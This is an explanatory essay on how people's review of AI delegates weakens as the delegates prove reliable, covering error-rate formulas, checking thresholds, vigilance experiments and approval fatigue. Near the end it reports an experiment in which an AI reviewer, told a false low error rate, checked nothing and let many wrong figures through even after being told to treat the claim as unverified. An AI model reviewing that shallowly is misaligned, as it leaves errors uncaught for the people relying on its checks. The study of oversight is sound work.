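# How people check an AI delegate less when it is usually right about them

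## What it means to review an AI delegate

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts for one person, guided by a model of what that person wants. It may buy things, arrange meetings or answer messages. For example, a delegate might reorder a household's groceries every week. In the first month, the user reads every item in each confirmation. Nothing is ever wrong, so by the third month the user checks only the total, and by the sixth the user no longer opens the confirmations. Then one order contains ordinary milk instead of lactose-free, and the user doesn't notice the mistake until breakfast.

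Products close to this already exist. Amazon lets US customers tell its shopping assistant to restock pet food or detergent on a schedule. Axios' *SpaceXAI and Gopuff help you shop for more stuff* (2026) describes an assistant from the delivery company Gopuff that fills a cart from its memory of past purchases and predicts when the coffee is running low. AI agents also make shopping mistakes. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported that the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. His AI agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart, and Smith had checked out himself. We can't tell from one anecdote whether he used to read his carts more carefully, but the error did get past a point where he could have stopped it.

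### The terms

Review means any check the user makes of what the delegate proposes, is doing or has done. The review rate is the share of the delegate's actions that the user checks. The error rate is the share of its actions that the user would reject if fully informed, and reliability is one minus the error rate. Errors are judged by the user's own wishes, so a delegate can order coffee flawlessly and still make an error if the user stopped wanting coffee last week. An action the user approved is still an error if they would have rejected it when fully informed.

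The detection rate is the share of errors in the checked actions that the user notices. An uncaught error is one that takes effect because the user either did not check the action or checked it and missed the error. Suppose a delegate places 200 orders and gets four wrong, an error rate of 2%. The user reads half the confirmations, including those for two of the wrong orders, and notices one of the two errors. The review rate and detection rate are both 50%, and three errors go uncaught. A reminder to read every confirmation might have helped the user catch the two errors in the unread half, but it would not have helped with the one the user read and missed.

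Review decay is a fall in the review rate, the detection rate or both as the delegate builds up a record of correct actions. In the grocery case, the unopened confirmations show that the review rate fell. A falling detection rate is harder to see, because a user can keep opening every confirmation while taking in less of each one.

### Before, during and after

A user can approve an agent's action beforehand, watch it live or check it afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents, and their answers give a fair idea of what each kind of review involves. The developers were heavy users, 12 of them worked at one company, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, with an earlier generation of agents. Someone using an agent for household shopping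 probably does less of everything they described.

Approving beforehand can mean setting limits ("never spend more than $150"), agreeing on a plan, or answering an approval prompt, in which the delegate asks for the user's consent before it acts. Setting limits takes foresight, and the developers set theirs to guard against failures they had already met or could imagine. Answering a prompt takes less foresight, but the prompt works only if it contains the information the user needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. A prompt to buy one carton of milk at $4.29 looks the same whether the fridge is empty or already holds three cartons.

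Reviewing a plan can be a weak check on an agent's work. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a deployment in which engineers approved 82% of an AI tool's plans, but notes that approval does not show how carefully anyone read them. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed later treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, so for them reviewing the plan had partly replaced checking the work.

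Watching live means paying attention at the delegate's pace, and the developers rarely did. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who opened the logs skimmed them. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had split the work into small pieces that finished quickly. The developers did notice indirect signs, such as a run that went on abnormally long. Catching a mistake midway didn't always help. One developer found that a redirected agent stayed off course, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. With groceries, watching live would mean looking on while the delegate fills the cart, which would take up most of the time the delegate is meant to save.

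The developers talked most about checking afterwards, when the user has to compare the finished result with what they wanted while they can still undo it. They put more effort into checking when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Checking was hard because people who had not written the code understood it only on the surface, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Every correction also needed a new review, because the agent might have changed something else along the way. A grocery order is much easier to read than code, but it can be cancelled only for a limited time, and a sent message is hard to take back.

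The product designer partly decides which of these moments a user gets. With Amazon's scheduled restocking, the assistant can add items to the cart for the customer to review and check out. The same assistant can also buy an item automatically when its price drops to a target, in which case the customer approves the rule beforehand and sees the purchase only afterward. Shoppers seem to care about the difference. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which argues that knowing what someone likes does not by itself justify buying it for them, cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let the purchase go through autonomously.

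### The monitoring role

People worried about this kind of job long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the operators of industrial process plants. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to check that the automatic system worked correctly and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it did not.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought people could not do the watching part. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make the operator keep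 a log, but Bainbridge objected that people can copy out numbers without taking them in. Similarly, a user can tap "confirm" on a grocery list without taking in what is on it.

In another respect, the delegate's user is better placed than the operator. Engineers installed the automatic controller because it did the job better than the operator, who therefore often had no good basis for judging which of its decisions were acceptable. The grocery user has that basis, or can get it by opening the fridge. Unlike the user, though, the operator had monitoring as a job and alarms to help with it. An alarm could warn the user about an unwanted carton of milk only if some other system could detect that it was unwanted.

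### Four processes that weaken review

People run together several processes that weaken review, and since these leave different traces in behaviour it is worth keeping them apart.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A complacent user's review rate would fall over weeks as correct orders accumulate, and would probably jump after a mistake the user notices. But a falling review rate does not prove complacency. Someone who stops reading confirmations from a delegate that errs once in two years, on items worth a few dollars, may be making a sound decision. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, includes people who stopped checking deliberately and people who may have stopped without noticing. One examined the system's work at first, then decided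 to leave it alone once it was doing a good job. Another admitted that when really busy, they might not even realise they had stopped evaluating.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. It develops over minutes, and a rest should undo much of it. A user checking sixty items in one sitting would miss more errors in the last twenty than in the first twenty, and this could happen on the delegate's first day. A related effect, the prevalence effect, is that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This doesn't require a long watch, so a user who expects nothing to be wrong may overlook an error as early as the third item, such as the wrong milk.

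Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. The person may be paying close attention, but only to the recommendation. For example, a delegate proposes dinner on Thursday, and the user reads the proposal carefully, finds it sensible and accepts without opening the calendar, which shows a clash. An experimenter can detect this bias by making contrary evidence easy to find and seeing whether people consult it, or by comparing the choices people make with and without the recommendation.

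A user who clicks out of habit is responding to the look of a prompt, and approves it quickly and at a steady speed whatever it contains. Earlier research on computer security, summarised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that few users attend to or understand permission screens when they install software, and that people accept a consent dialog more or less automatically if it resembles familiar boilerplate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify such "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability of agents. Current products invite this fatigue, since the commercial agents examined in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, rely on asking the user each time.

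Turning approval prompts off altogether is different from approving them out of habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributed 80 of 290 user reports to users who had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful reader could not have given informed consent. The settings record a user's decision to turn prompts off, but when a user approves every prompt out of habit, the log still shows a review rate of 100%. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

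Logs alone will not distinguish between these processes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. Missing one is direct evidence that review has weakened, although finding out why would also require the timing of the approval and a record of what the user had opened. But Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to artificially raise a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

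### Silent and visible errors

Review matters mostly for silent errors, which look like success. Users find out about visible errors anyway, such as when a payment fails or a shop cancels the order. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industry, where an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so "camouflages" it until the trend is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

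Dissanayake and colleagues tested how much the difference matters. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and participants readily noticed the problem. In the last two, it had a defect that the checks missed. Participants had heard at the start that the checks covered only basic functions. One of these silent defects made a billing program ignore refunds.

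Participants went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71. In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code, which would not necessarily have exposed the missing refunds. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and did not recognize what it meant. Participants usually did not realize they had failed, and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

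So people can check nearly every task and still miss most of the defects. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Afterwards, participants chose their checks better. They recognised 54% of defects, up from 31%, though they made extra checks about as often as before (91.4% of silent-defect tasks, against 91.7%).

Another result looks like rapid review decay. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. The agent was also wrong in four of the six tasks, so the experiment cannot show how months of correct work would affect a user.

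Silent errors also make the delegate's record look better than it is. A user who never opens the confirmations learns only of visible errors and the few silent ones that come to light later, and counts the tasks with undiscovered errors as successes. The less the user checks, the better the delegate seems, which gives the user a reason to check even less.

### Two versions of the claim

The claim that people check a delegate less when it is usually right, and so let its rare errors through, can mean two things. In the share version, people miss a larger share of a delegate's errors as it becomes more reliable. In the number version, they miss more errors over the same number of actions. The share version can be true while the number version is false, because a more reliable delegate makes fewer errors. For example, a user who used to catch five errors out of ten and now catches none out of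 two misses all of the errors instead of half, but that is two errors instead of five.

The share version is about human attention, and an experimenter can test it by planting errors and counting how many of them people find. The number version is about how much unwanted milk arrives. It is harder to establish because it depends on how often the delegate is wrong, and a user who has stopped checking can't easily know that.

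## When checking less is rational and when it lets more errors through

The number of errors that get past a user depends on the error rate (e), the review rate (c) and the detection rate (d). Multiplying c by d gives the share of errors that the user catches, so the uncaught errors per action, U, come to

U = e(1 − cd)

In the earlier example of 200 grocery orders, e was 2% and c and d were both 50%, so U is 1.5%, or three orders. The formula holds if the user is as likely to check a wrong action as a right one. Someone who can spot suspicious orders is more likely to check the wrong ones, so for them c should be the share of wrong orders they check.

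The table compares three delegates over 1,000 actions each. The rates are illustrative, not measurements.

| Delegate | Error rate | Review rate | Detection rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors uncaught | Share uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 80% | 100 | 72 | 28 | 28% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 60% | 50 | 9 | 41 | 82% |
| C | 1% | 10% | 60% | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 94% |

The share of errors that get through rises down the table, but the number of errors that get through rises and then falls. B makes half as many errors as A, but its user misses almost three times the share, so more get through. Fewer get through with C because it makes a fifth as many errors as B, and the share missed was already 82% with B, so it can't rise enough to make up for that.

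Users can't miss more than 100% of a delegate's errors, so the harm from review decay is limited. A lets 28 errors through, so any delegate with an error rate below 2.8% lets through fewer than A even if its user never checks anything. More careful users need a larger improvement to be sure of being no worse off. Someone who used to catch 72% of errors needs the new delegate to make about 3.6 times fewer errors, while someone who used to catch 95% needs it to make 20 times fewer. The danger is greatest with a delegate like B, which is accurate enough that people stop checking but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

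People may also hand over more work to a delegate that is usually right. If C's user gives it 3,000 actions instead of 1,000, about 28 errors get through, as many as with A. Whether that is a loss depends on how many mistakes the user would have made doing the extra 2,000 actions themselves.

### When a check pays for itself

A user who lets more errors through has not necessarily done anything wrong, because checking has a cost too. Let k be the cost of one check, mostly the user's time, and let L be the loss that the user averts by noticing an error while they can still fix it. A check finds an error with probability ed, so on average it saves edL. It pays when

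edL > k, or equivalently when e > k/(dL)

Suppose that catching a wrong purchase saves $40, that the user notices 80% of the errors they read, and that reading a confirmation takes half a minute, which they value at $0.25. The threshold error rate is then 0.25/(0.8 × 40), or about 0.8%, which is one wrong purchase in 128. The user should read every confirmation if the delegate errs more often than that, and none if it errs less often.

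Factories have long had a similar rule for inspecting parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed it in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, and Michel Baudin's blog (2017) gives the threshold as the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory inspects every piece if the defect rate is above that threshold and none if it is below. Deming's formula has no d, which amounts to assuming that inspection catches every bad piece. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* adds that the factory must know its average defect rate from past records and have a final test that always reveals a bad part before the product leaves. People using an AI delegate usually have no such records or final test.

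Under the all-or-nothing rule, a small improvement in a delegate near the threshold can lead to more unwanted purchases, even when the user makes no mistakes. With the illustrative figures above, a delegate with an error rate of 0.80% makes eight errors in 1,000 purchases. The user checks every purchase, and 1.6 errors get through. If the error rate falls to 0.75%, the user rightly stops checking, and all 7.5 errors get through. The user is still better off, because the total cost falls from $314 ($250 worth of time spent checking and $64 lost to uncaught errors) to $300, all of it from errors.

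The jump is so large because the user in this example either reads a confirmation or doesn't. When a check can be longer or shorter, as many can, the result is different. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend looking for an error in an AI's draft. Each extra minute reduces the chance that an error remains unfound by the same proportion. The worker does best to stop once that chance is too small to justify another minute. That threshold depends on how fast the worker finds errors and how much harm an error does, but not on how likely an error was to begin with. So the worker checks a worse AI for longer, and the same number of errors get through.

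In Lijo's illustrative example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The worker should spend about 16 minutes on each check if the AI is wrong in 20% of drafts, and about nine if it is wrong in 5%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate drops below 0.85%, when the worker stops checking. But the result changes slightly if the worker stops at the first error found instead of reading to the end. In that version, the share of drafts that went out with an error rose from 0.60% with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time to 0.84% with one that was wrong 2% of the time.

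A five-line order confirmation is close to the all-or-nothing case, while a week's travel itinerary is closer to Lijo's. A rising share of uncaught errors doesn't show that the user is behaving badly in either case.

Checking less can also be rational for a worker but bad for their employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. Workers weigh the effort against their own benefit from success, but the employer bears losses that workers may not feel. Some workers therefore delegate too much and verify too little from the employer's point of view, even though they are rational and have no false beliefs about the AI. The changes are abrupt here too. For any given level of verification, a worker gains most by delegating everything or nothing, so a tiny difference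 in skill at spotting errors can lead two similar workers to opposite habits.

Something similar can happen with a personal delegate. If it sends six colleagues the wrong time for a meeting, most of the wasted time is theirs. A user who counts only their own inconvenience in L will check less than the colleagues would like. Whether to call that complacency depends on whose losses the user should consider when deciding how much to check.

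People do seem to respond to these factors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on running such systems, describes research in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. The book argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. But a consequence can feel remote without being small, so a user may apply the rule correctly but with the wrong value of L.

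When a task has many steps, the user also has to decide when to check. A delegate that books a trip may get the date wrong in the second step and then choose flights, a hotel and a restaurant to match. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate the checkpoints that minimise a user's expected time. They weigh the time each confirmation takes against the time needed to trace an error, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checking at these points took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. In an earlier study of eight people supervising real agents, participants were content with fewer confirmations when accuracy was high.

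Their model assumes that a user who confirms a step is always right about it, so it leaves out missed errors. But the eight people they watched failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings, where it was hard to say whether a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport was a mistake.

### Learning the error rate

To use the threshold, a user needs an estimate of the error rate, which most users have to get from experience. Suppose a user starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n purchases without an error, the user should expect an error rate of 1/(n + 2), which is one in three after one purchase and one in ten after eight. The expected rate drops below the threshold of one in 128 after 127 error-free purchases. At three purchases a week, the user would stop checking after about ten months.

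How long the user should keep checking depends heavily on the stakes. If an error costs $5 instead of $40, and the other illustrative figures stay the same, the threshold is one in 16 and the user can stop checking after 15 clean purchases. If an error costs $400, they need 1,279. The starting assumption also matters, and most people who buy a product expect it to work more than half the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's results on standard tests, then updating the estimate after each success or failure.

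After 127 purchases, the expected error rate is below the threshold, but there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is above it and that checking remains worthwhile. A user who thinks ahead should check for a little longer, since each check also helps them decide what to do with later purchases. Lijo proposes a stricter test, in which the user keeps checking until they are 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold. The number of clean checks in a row this requires is about three divided by the threshold, or about 380 purchases in the $40 example.

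People do not learn quite this way. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with advice from an automated system. After each ship, the students found out whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The system's accuracy changed without warning, in one condition from 95% to 55%. On average, the students' estimates followed these changes but lagged behind and never fully caught up. The latest outcomes also had a large effect on the estimates, which the simple counting model above can't explain because it gives the first purchase as much weight as the most recent one.

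The delta rule, one of the alternatives that Strickland and colleagues tested, gives recent outcomes more weight. After each outcome, the person's estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it. Suppose a user starts by expecting errors half the time, and their estimate moves a tenth of the way after each purchase. It drops below the one-in-128 threshold after 40 clean purchases. If they then notice an error, their estimate rises to about 11% and they start checking again, but they stop after 25 more clean purchases. Someone who counted all purchases equally and noticed an error on the 128th would need another 127 clean ones before they stopped checking again. A user who gives recent purchases more weight would therefore react strongly to an error, but the effect would soon fade.

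The ship experiments are at best a rough guide to how people learn about very rare errors, because the advice was wrong at least 5% of the time. The students also found out the truth about every case, while users of an AI delegate do not.

### Errors the user never notices

A user who checks every purchase observes only the errors they notice, which occur at the rate ed rather than the full error rate e. This is enough to decide whether to keep checking, because the benefit of a check is edL and the user can estimate ed without knowing e or d separately. In the $40 example, checking is worthwhile if the user notices an error in more than 0.625% of the purchases they check. A user who starts with no idea of that rate would need to see 159 purchases that look clean before their estimate fell below 0.625%, compared with 127 for a user who always learns the truth.

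Unnoticed errors still do harm, so they matter when deciding whether to use the delegate at all. Suppose that delating a purchase saves the user $0.75 worth of time, that each error costs $40, and that the user has noticed errors in 0.5% of purchases. Errors then seem to cost $0.20 per purchase, so delegating seems worthwhile. But if the user notices only one error in five, the true error rate is 2.5% and unchecked errors cost $1 per purchase. More checking wouldn't help, since each check would cost $0.25 and save $0.20. The user would be better off taking the task back, but the errors they have noticed wouldn't lead them to do so. These figures are illustrative, but the same thing can happen wherever errors are hard to recognise, such as when a delegate regularly pays slightly too much.

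Once users stop checking, they learn only from errors that surface by themselves, and occasional checks add little. A user who reads one confirmation in ten and notices 80% of the errors in those catches 8% of all errors, or one in every 12 or 13 on average. Someone who reads every confirmation with the same skill usually catches the first or second error.

This matters most when a delegate gets worse. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, the user who reads everything would notice the first error after about 25 purchases on average, and the spot-checker after about 250. The error rate could also rise if the user's wishes changed.

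A user who thinks too badly of a delegate keeps checking, and so collects the evidence that would correct them. A user who thinks too well of it stops, and doesn't. Overconfidence also costs more. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of what it really is saves about 12 minutes on each task but causes enough damage later to end up 33.5 minutes behind. A worker who believes it is ten times too high loses only seven minutes. (The larger figure applies to an AI with an error rate above about 8.5%. With a better one, the overconfident worker doesn't check at all and loses less.)

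### When losses are very unequal

Errors in real purchases seldom all cost the same, although we have assumed so far that they do. Suppose a delegate makes 100 purchases, and an error would cost $5 on 99 of them and $2,000 on the other. The average loss per error is about $25, which puts the threshold for checking at an error rate of 1.25%. If the delegate's error rate is 0.5%, a user who goes by the average will never check.

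That is the right decision for the 99 small purchases, which need checking only if more than 6.25% go wrong. The large one is worth checking if its chance of going wrong is above one in 6,400. Checking it costs $0.25 and saves $8 on average. A user who checks only that purchase has a review rate of 1% and catches hardly any errors, but cuts the expected loss from about $12.50 to about $4.50. A low review rate may therefore reflect neglect or good judgment, and telling which requires weighting the uncaught errors by their cost rather than just counting them.

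Unequal losses also make experience a poor guide. A user who has seen 127 clean grocery orders has good evidence about groceries but very little about a $2,000 booking, which the delegate may handle differently. By the counting rule, they would need 6,399 clean bookings of that kind before they could stop checking, which is more than anyone makes. For rare and expensive actions, it is sensible to decide in advance to always check, whatever the delegate's record.

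### Moray's objection

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed failures do not show that an operator was complacent, though researchers have often taken them as evidence of it. Moray made the argument again in 2003. An operator with several instruments has to look at them in turn, and one can go wrong while the operator is rightly looking at another. Even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

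Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame implied by the word "complacency". They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

In the $40 example, a user who reads no confirmations misses every error. Reading none is optimal if the delegate's error rate is 0.5%, which is below the checking threshold, but complacent if the rate is 5%, which is above it. The objection matters because a researcher who recorded only that the user missed every error could not tell which was the case.

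One way to answer Moray is to work out the best way to divide attention and use it as the standard. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, though, when it should have become less efficient if a growing record of success had been making them complacent. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

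Their result also shows how much a standard for checking depends on the costs it includes. Under the checking rule above, the best review rate depends directly on reliability, but in their simulation reliability did not affect it at all. Two researchers could therefore agree on how much a person checked and disagree about whether it was too little.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), emphasizes the role of attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one. This helps predict when monitoring will suffer, but it doesn't settle whether checking less is a mistake, because a person with other things to do has a good reason to look at the automation less.

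Another response is to stop using the word. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance summarises, recommended asking how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate. Under the checking rule, someone who fails to see a risk has e or L wrong, while someone who sees the risk and accepts it has both right and thinks the check isn't worth the effort.

Sometimes it is clear that people checked too little, even without an exact standard for how much checking is rational. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 at Bessacarr in England, where a team of railway workers walked back along a line that was open to trains. They had done the same safely earlier that day and assumed it would be safe again. One safe walk is almost no evidence about the chance of a rare accident, and they could have been killed, so avoiding the expense and delay of stopping the trains could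 not plausibly have justified the walk. The team agreed that they had been complacent.

With AI, the stakes are often less clear. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes on average, and 70.6% got the right answer. Those without it took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have judged, correctly, that a wrong answer in an experiment would have little consequence for them. As Lijo points out, the published data fit both explanations, and an experimenter could distinguish between them by varying the stakes or telling people the true error rate.

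Lijo ran an experiment of this kind with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of a person. The model reviewed short financial briefs that each contained nine figures. Lijo told it that looking up a figure would take three minutes and letting an error through would lose ten hours, so checking every figure was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, the model mostly followed this rule. At 2% it usually checked nothing, and from 10% upwards it checked every figure. Lijo then told it that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when Lijo gave it the true rate.

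By Moray's standard the reviewer was at most slightly complacent, since checking nothing was close to the best response to a 3% error rate. Lijo estimates that looking up a single figure beats both checking nothing and checking everything, by under a minute per brief at a 2% error rate and by about four minutes at 5%. The reviewer's harmful mistake was its false belief, and a warning did not correct it. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 reviews but still checked nothing. An AI that follows the trade-off in its instructions is weak evidence about people. But an experimenter could set the same trade-off for people by paying them for the time they save and charging them for the errors they miss.

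## Laboratory studies of watching for rare events

A user who opens every confirmation can still miss errors, and will probably miss a larger share of them after a long spell of checking or when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1940s. Most of their experiments required people to look at everything, so the results concern the detection rate and provide little evidence about how often a user would choose to look.

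### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more and more of the signals on their screens as a watch went on, although they had extensive training and obviously wanted to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

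In place of the radar, Mackworth used a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white dial in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step on no more than about one movement in a hundred, and participants had to report each skip. In the two-hour version, they missed about 16% of the skips in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Most of the decline came between the first and second half hours.

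Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes several variations of Mackworth's experiment. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Participants who were also waiting for a telephone message did worse overall, but they improved sharply after an hour, when they received the message, which encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth told others to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone, but the warning made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, adds that feedback on performance could also reduce or eliminate the decline.

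Later researchers found the same decline many times, though it is often small. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was greater with moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He called the decline "more presumed than established" because few of the studies had properly measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began, and most gave them very little practice. Many also averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which would hide the steepest part of the fall. A later analysis by Teichner, cited by the National Academies, found that at least half of the final loss occurred in the first 15 minutes.

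### Two ways to miss a signal

An observer may miss a signal because it looks like everything else, or because it looks slightly odd but not odd enough to report. In the early 1960s, vigilance researchers took up signal detection theory, which separates these two causes. Sensitivity is how far apart signals and non-signals are in the observer's perception, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how odd something has to look before the observer reports it.

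Suppose each line of a grocery order gives the user some impression of wrongness, which averages 0 for correct lines and 3 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A user who queries everything above 2 catches 84% of the wrong lines and needlessly queries 2.3% of the correct ones. If the user raises this criterion to 2.5, catches fall to 69% and needless queries to 0.6%. If the criterion stays at 2 but sensitivity drops, so that wrong lines average 2.5, catches also fall to 69% but needless queries stay at 2.3%. A researcher who counts only catches therefore can't tell a higher criterion from lower sensitivity.

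Most of the early studies that counted both detections and false alarms found that people adopted a stricter criterion. The psychologist John Swets reviewed these studies in 1977 and concluded that the stricter criterion often explained the whole decline in detections and almost always explained part of it. Two years later, Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But a 1995 analysis by See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered.

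*The vigilance decrement* also raises the possibility that people stop looking for part of the watch. Someone who is daydreaming makes neither correct detections nor false alarms, which in the data looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the counts of these responses alone whether a user saw that the AI had ordered the wrong milk and let it pass, or was thinking about something else.

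### Boredom or exhaustion

Psychologists also disagree about why performance declines. Some favor underload theories, in which the task is so monotonous that people get bored and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. Others favor overload theories, in which watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the observer can replenish it.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for both underload and overload as explanations for why performance declines during a task. In favour of underload, people report more wandering thoughts as a task goes on, and some do worse on an undemanding task than when they have two tasks at once. Making the task more varied or engaging can help. In favour of overload, several experiments found a steeper decline when the task was more demanding, and lack of sleep made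 the decline worse. People also describe these tasks as stressful, which is unexpected if they have too little to do.

A driving experiment shows how hard it is to decide between the theories. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) summarises the study, by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton of Rice and Texas Tech. Sixty licensed drivers, mostly students, each spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself at 60 miles an hour along a foggy rural road. Every two or four seconds they passed a vehicle waiting at an intersection, which was visible for a third of a second. About one vehicle in 19 stuck out 15 inches into their lane. The automation could not detect these vehicles, so the drivers had to press a button when they saw one.

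In the first ten minutes, the drivers caught at best about 88% of the dangerous vehicles. Detection then fell, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second. Over the whole drive it dropped by 6% when vehicles came slowly and on a predictable side of the road, and by 20% when they came quickly and on either side. False alarms also fell, so the drivers had become stricter about which vehicles they called dangerous. This may be because dangerous vehicles had been about twice as common in the practice drive. But the practice drive can't explain why the drivers' sensitivity, their ability to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones, also fell.

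The researchers took the results as support for overload theory because drivers caught fewer hazards when the task was more demanding. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a harder task should produce more misses from the start whichever theory is right. Overload theory also predicts a steeper decline on the harder task. The average decline was steeper there (20% against 6%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

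DeLucia suggested that people might also get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. The experiment could not test this, because the automation was equally reliable for everyone and no group drove without it. The drivers also knew that these hazards were entirely their responsibility and, unlike drivers on real roads, they had handed in their phones.

Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested underload and overload theories against each other more directly. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video of a partly automated drive and asked them to spot oncoming cars that crossed the centre line. Some participants also answered occasional general-knowledge questions, while others answered questions about the road that required them to look around. Underload theories predicted that both kinds of question would improve performance, and that the road questions would help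 more because they were more engaging. Overload theories predicted that both would worsen it, and that the road questions would do more harm because they used the same visual attention as the main task.

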